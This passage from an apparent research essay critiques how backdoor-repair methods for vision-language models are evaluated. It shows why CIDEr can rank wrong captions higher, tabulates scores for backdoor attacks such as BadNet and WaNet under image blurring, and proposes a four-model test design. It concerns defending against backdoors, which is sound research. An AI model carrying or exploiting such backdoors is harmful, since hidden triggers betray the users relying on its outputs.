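Resetting only some weights to their public values can leave a model less capable than the public version. Suppose a number passes through two layers, and the public adapter multiplies it by 1 in each. Fine-tuning changes these weights to 2 and 0.5, so both adapters return the number unchanged. If the repair resets only the second weight, the adapter doubles the number, which neither the public nor the fine-tuned adapter would do. Brief fine-tuning moves weights much less than this, so real mismatches should be far smaller, but only a test on other tasks can show that they are harmless.

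A partial reset could also improve other tasks. Fine-tuning on captions can make a model forget some of what it knew, as apparently happened with Qwen2.5-VL in *BackdoorVLM*, and resetting part of the adapter may recover it. A gain of a point or two after PSR or OrthoPurify might be recovered knowledge, and the model could at the same time lose some of the skill it was fine-tuned to learn. Reporting only the score on other tasks, or only the score on the fine-tuned task, would be one-sided.

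### Why CIDEr can't fill the gap

Because CIDEr rewards writing like COCO's annotators, it can rank a wrong caption above a correct one. Take a photograph of a man riding a motorcycle down a street, and count only single content words, all with equal weight. The human caption contains "man", "riding", "motorcycle" and "street". One model writes "a man riding a bicycle down a street", which shares three of its four content words with the human caption:

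similarity = 3 ÷ √(4 × 4) = 0.75

Another model writes "a man in a red jacket riding a motorcycle past a bakery with an open sign". It has eight content words and also shares three:

similarity = 3 ÷ √(4 × 8) = 0.53

The second caption is correct and more informative, but it scores lower than the one that gets the vehicle wrong. Real CIDEr gives rare words more weight, which would increase the penalty for "bicycle" but also for "bakery", which no annotator mentioned. The length penalty in CIDEr-D also lowers the longer caption's score.

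In the CleanSight experiments, Zhang and colleagues used a simple baseline that blurred every test image and mixed 70% of the blurred version with 30% of the original. Their formula gives a blur radius of about 20 pixels for a picture 480 pixels high and at least as wide. The table shows the effect on clean images.

| Attack on the model | CIDEr on COCO, sharp → blurred | Accuracy on VQAv2 (%), sharp → blurred |
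|---|---|---|
| BadNet | 135.70 → 140.88 | 62.89 → 58.98 |
| Blended | 125.39 → 114.39 | 67.06 → 41.02 |
| ISSBA | 125.07 → 122.30 | 65.49 → 61.46 |
| WaNet | 126.88 → 121.68 | 68.10 → 27.47 |
| TrojVLM | 125.98 → 129.85 | 68.36 → 67.71 |
| VLOOD | 104.13 → 99.42 | 53.65 → 67.32 |

CIDEr rose for two of the six models after blurring and never fell by more than 9%, although blurring can't have added information to the pictures. Answer accuracy fell by 39% under Blended and by 60% under WaNet. A caption such as "a man riding a wave on a surfboard" needs only the outline of the scene, while a question about the colour of the surfboard's stripe needs the detail.

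The comparison is rough. The captioning and question-answering models had separately trained adapters, and blurring may have triggered some of the backdoors on clean images, which could explain part of the collapse under WaNet. Most of the reported attack rates are multiples of 1/256, so the test sets probably had 256 images, and a difference of five CIDEr points could be due to chance. Even so, a score that can rise when images lose most of their fine detail is poor evidence that a repair has preserved a model's ability to use it.

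A repair can also appear to reduce a model's capability when it has only changed the style of its captions. If the repair moves an adapter back towards its public weights, the model may return to longer captions and lose CIDEr points, even though it recognises images as well as before. An evaluator could check for this by asking for captions of a fixed length, or by asking yes/no questions about the same images, where writing style hardly matters.

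### What a fuller test would include

The CleanSight paper tests its defence on Qwen2-VL with VQAv2 questions alone, although its appendix describes the model as able to read text in images, link phrases to parts of a picture and reason over several images.

A wider test should start with reading text in images, because captions rarely show whether the model can do it. Counting and left-right questions would catch repairs that leave the model able to recognize a picture's subject but not its layout. Charts and scanned forms would test images that look nothing like COCO photographs, as CIFAR100 did for CLIP. Questions about several images at once would test whether small distortions in the visual tokens add up. Text-only questions would check the experiment itself, because repairing the adapter should leave those answers identical.

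Each test needs four models: the public model, one fine-tuned on clean data, the backdoored model and the repaired model. The cleanly fine-tuned model is needed because fine-tuning itself causes forgetting. Suppose the public model reads 70% of signs correctly, the cleanly fine-tuned one 64%, the backdoored one 63% and the repaired one 60%. Ordinary fine-tuning then accounts for 6 points of the loss, the poison for 1 and the repair for 3. A reader who saw results for only the public and repaired models would attribute all 10 points to the repair.

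The tests also have to be large enough to detect small losses. With 256 questions and an accuracy near 80%, the standard error is √(0.8 × 0.2 ÷ 256), or 2.5 points, so a real loss of two points could easily go unnoticed. Giving all four models the same questions and counting the answers that change from right to wrong would detect smaller losses and show which questions the repaired model can no longer answer.
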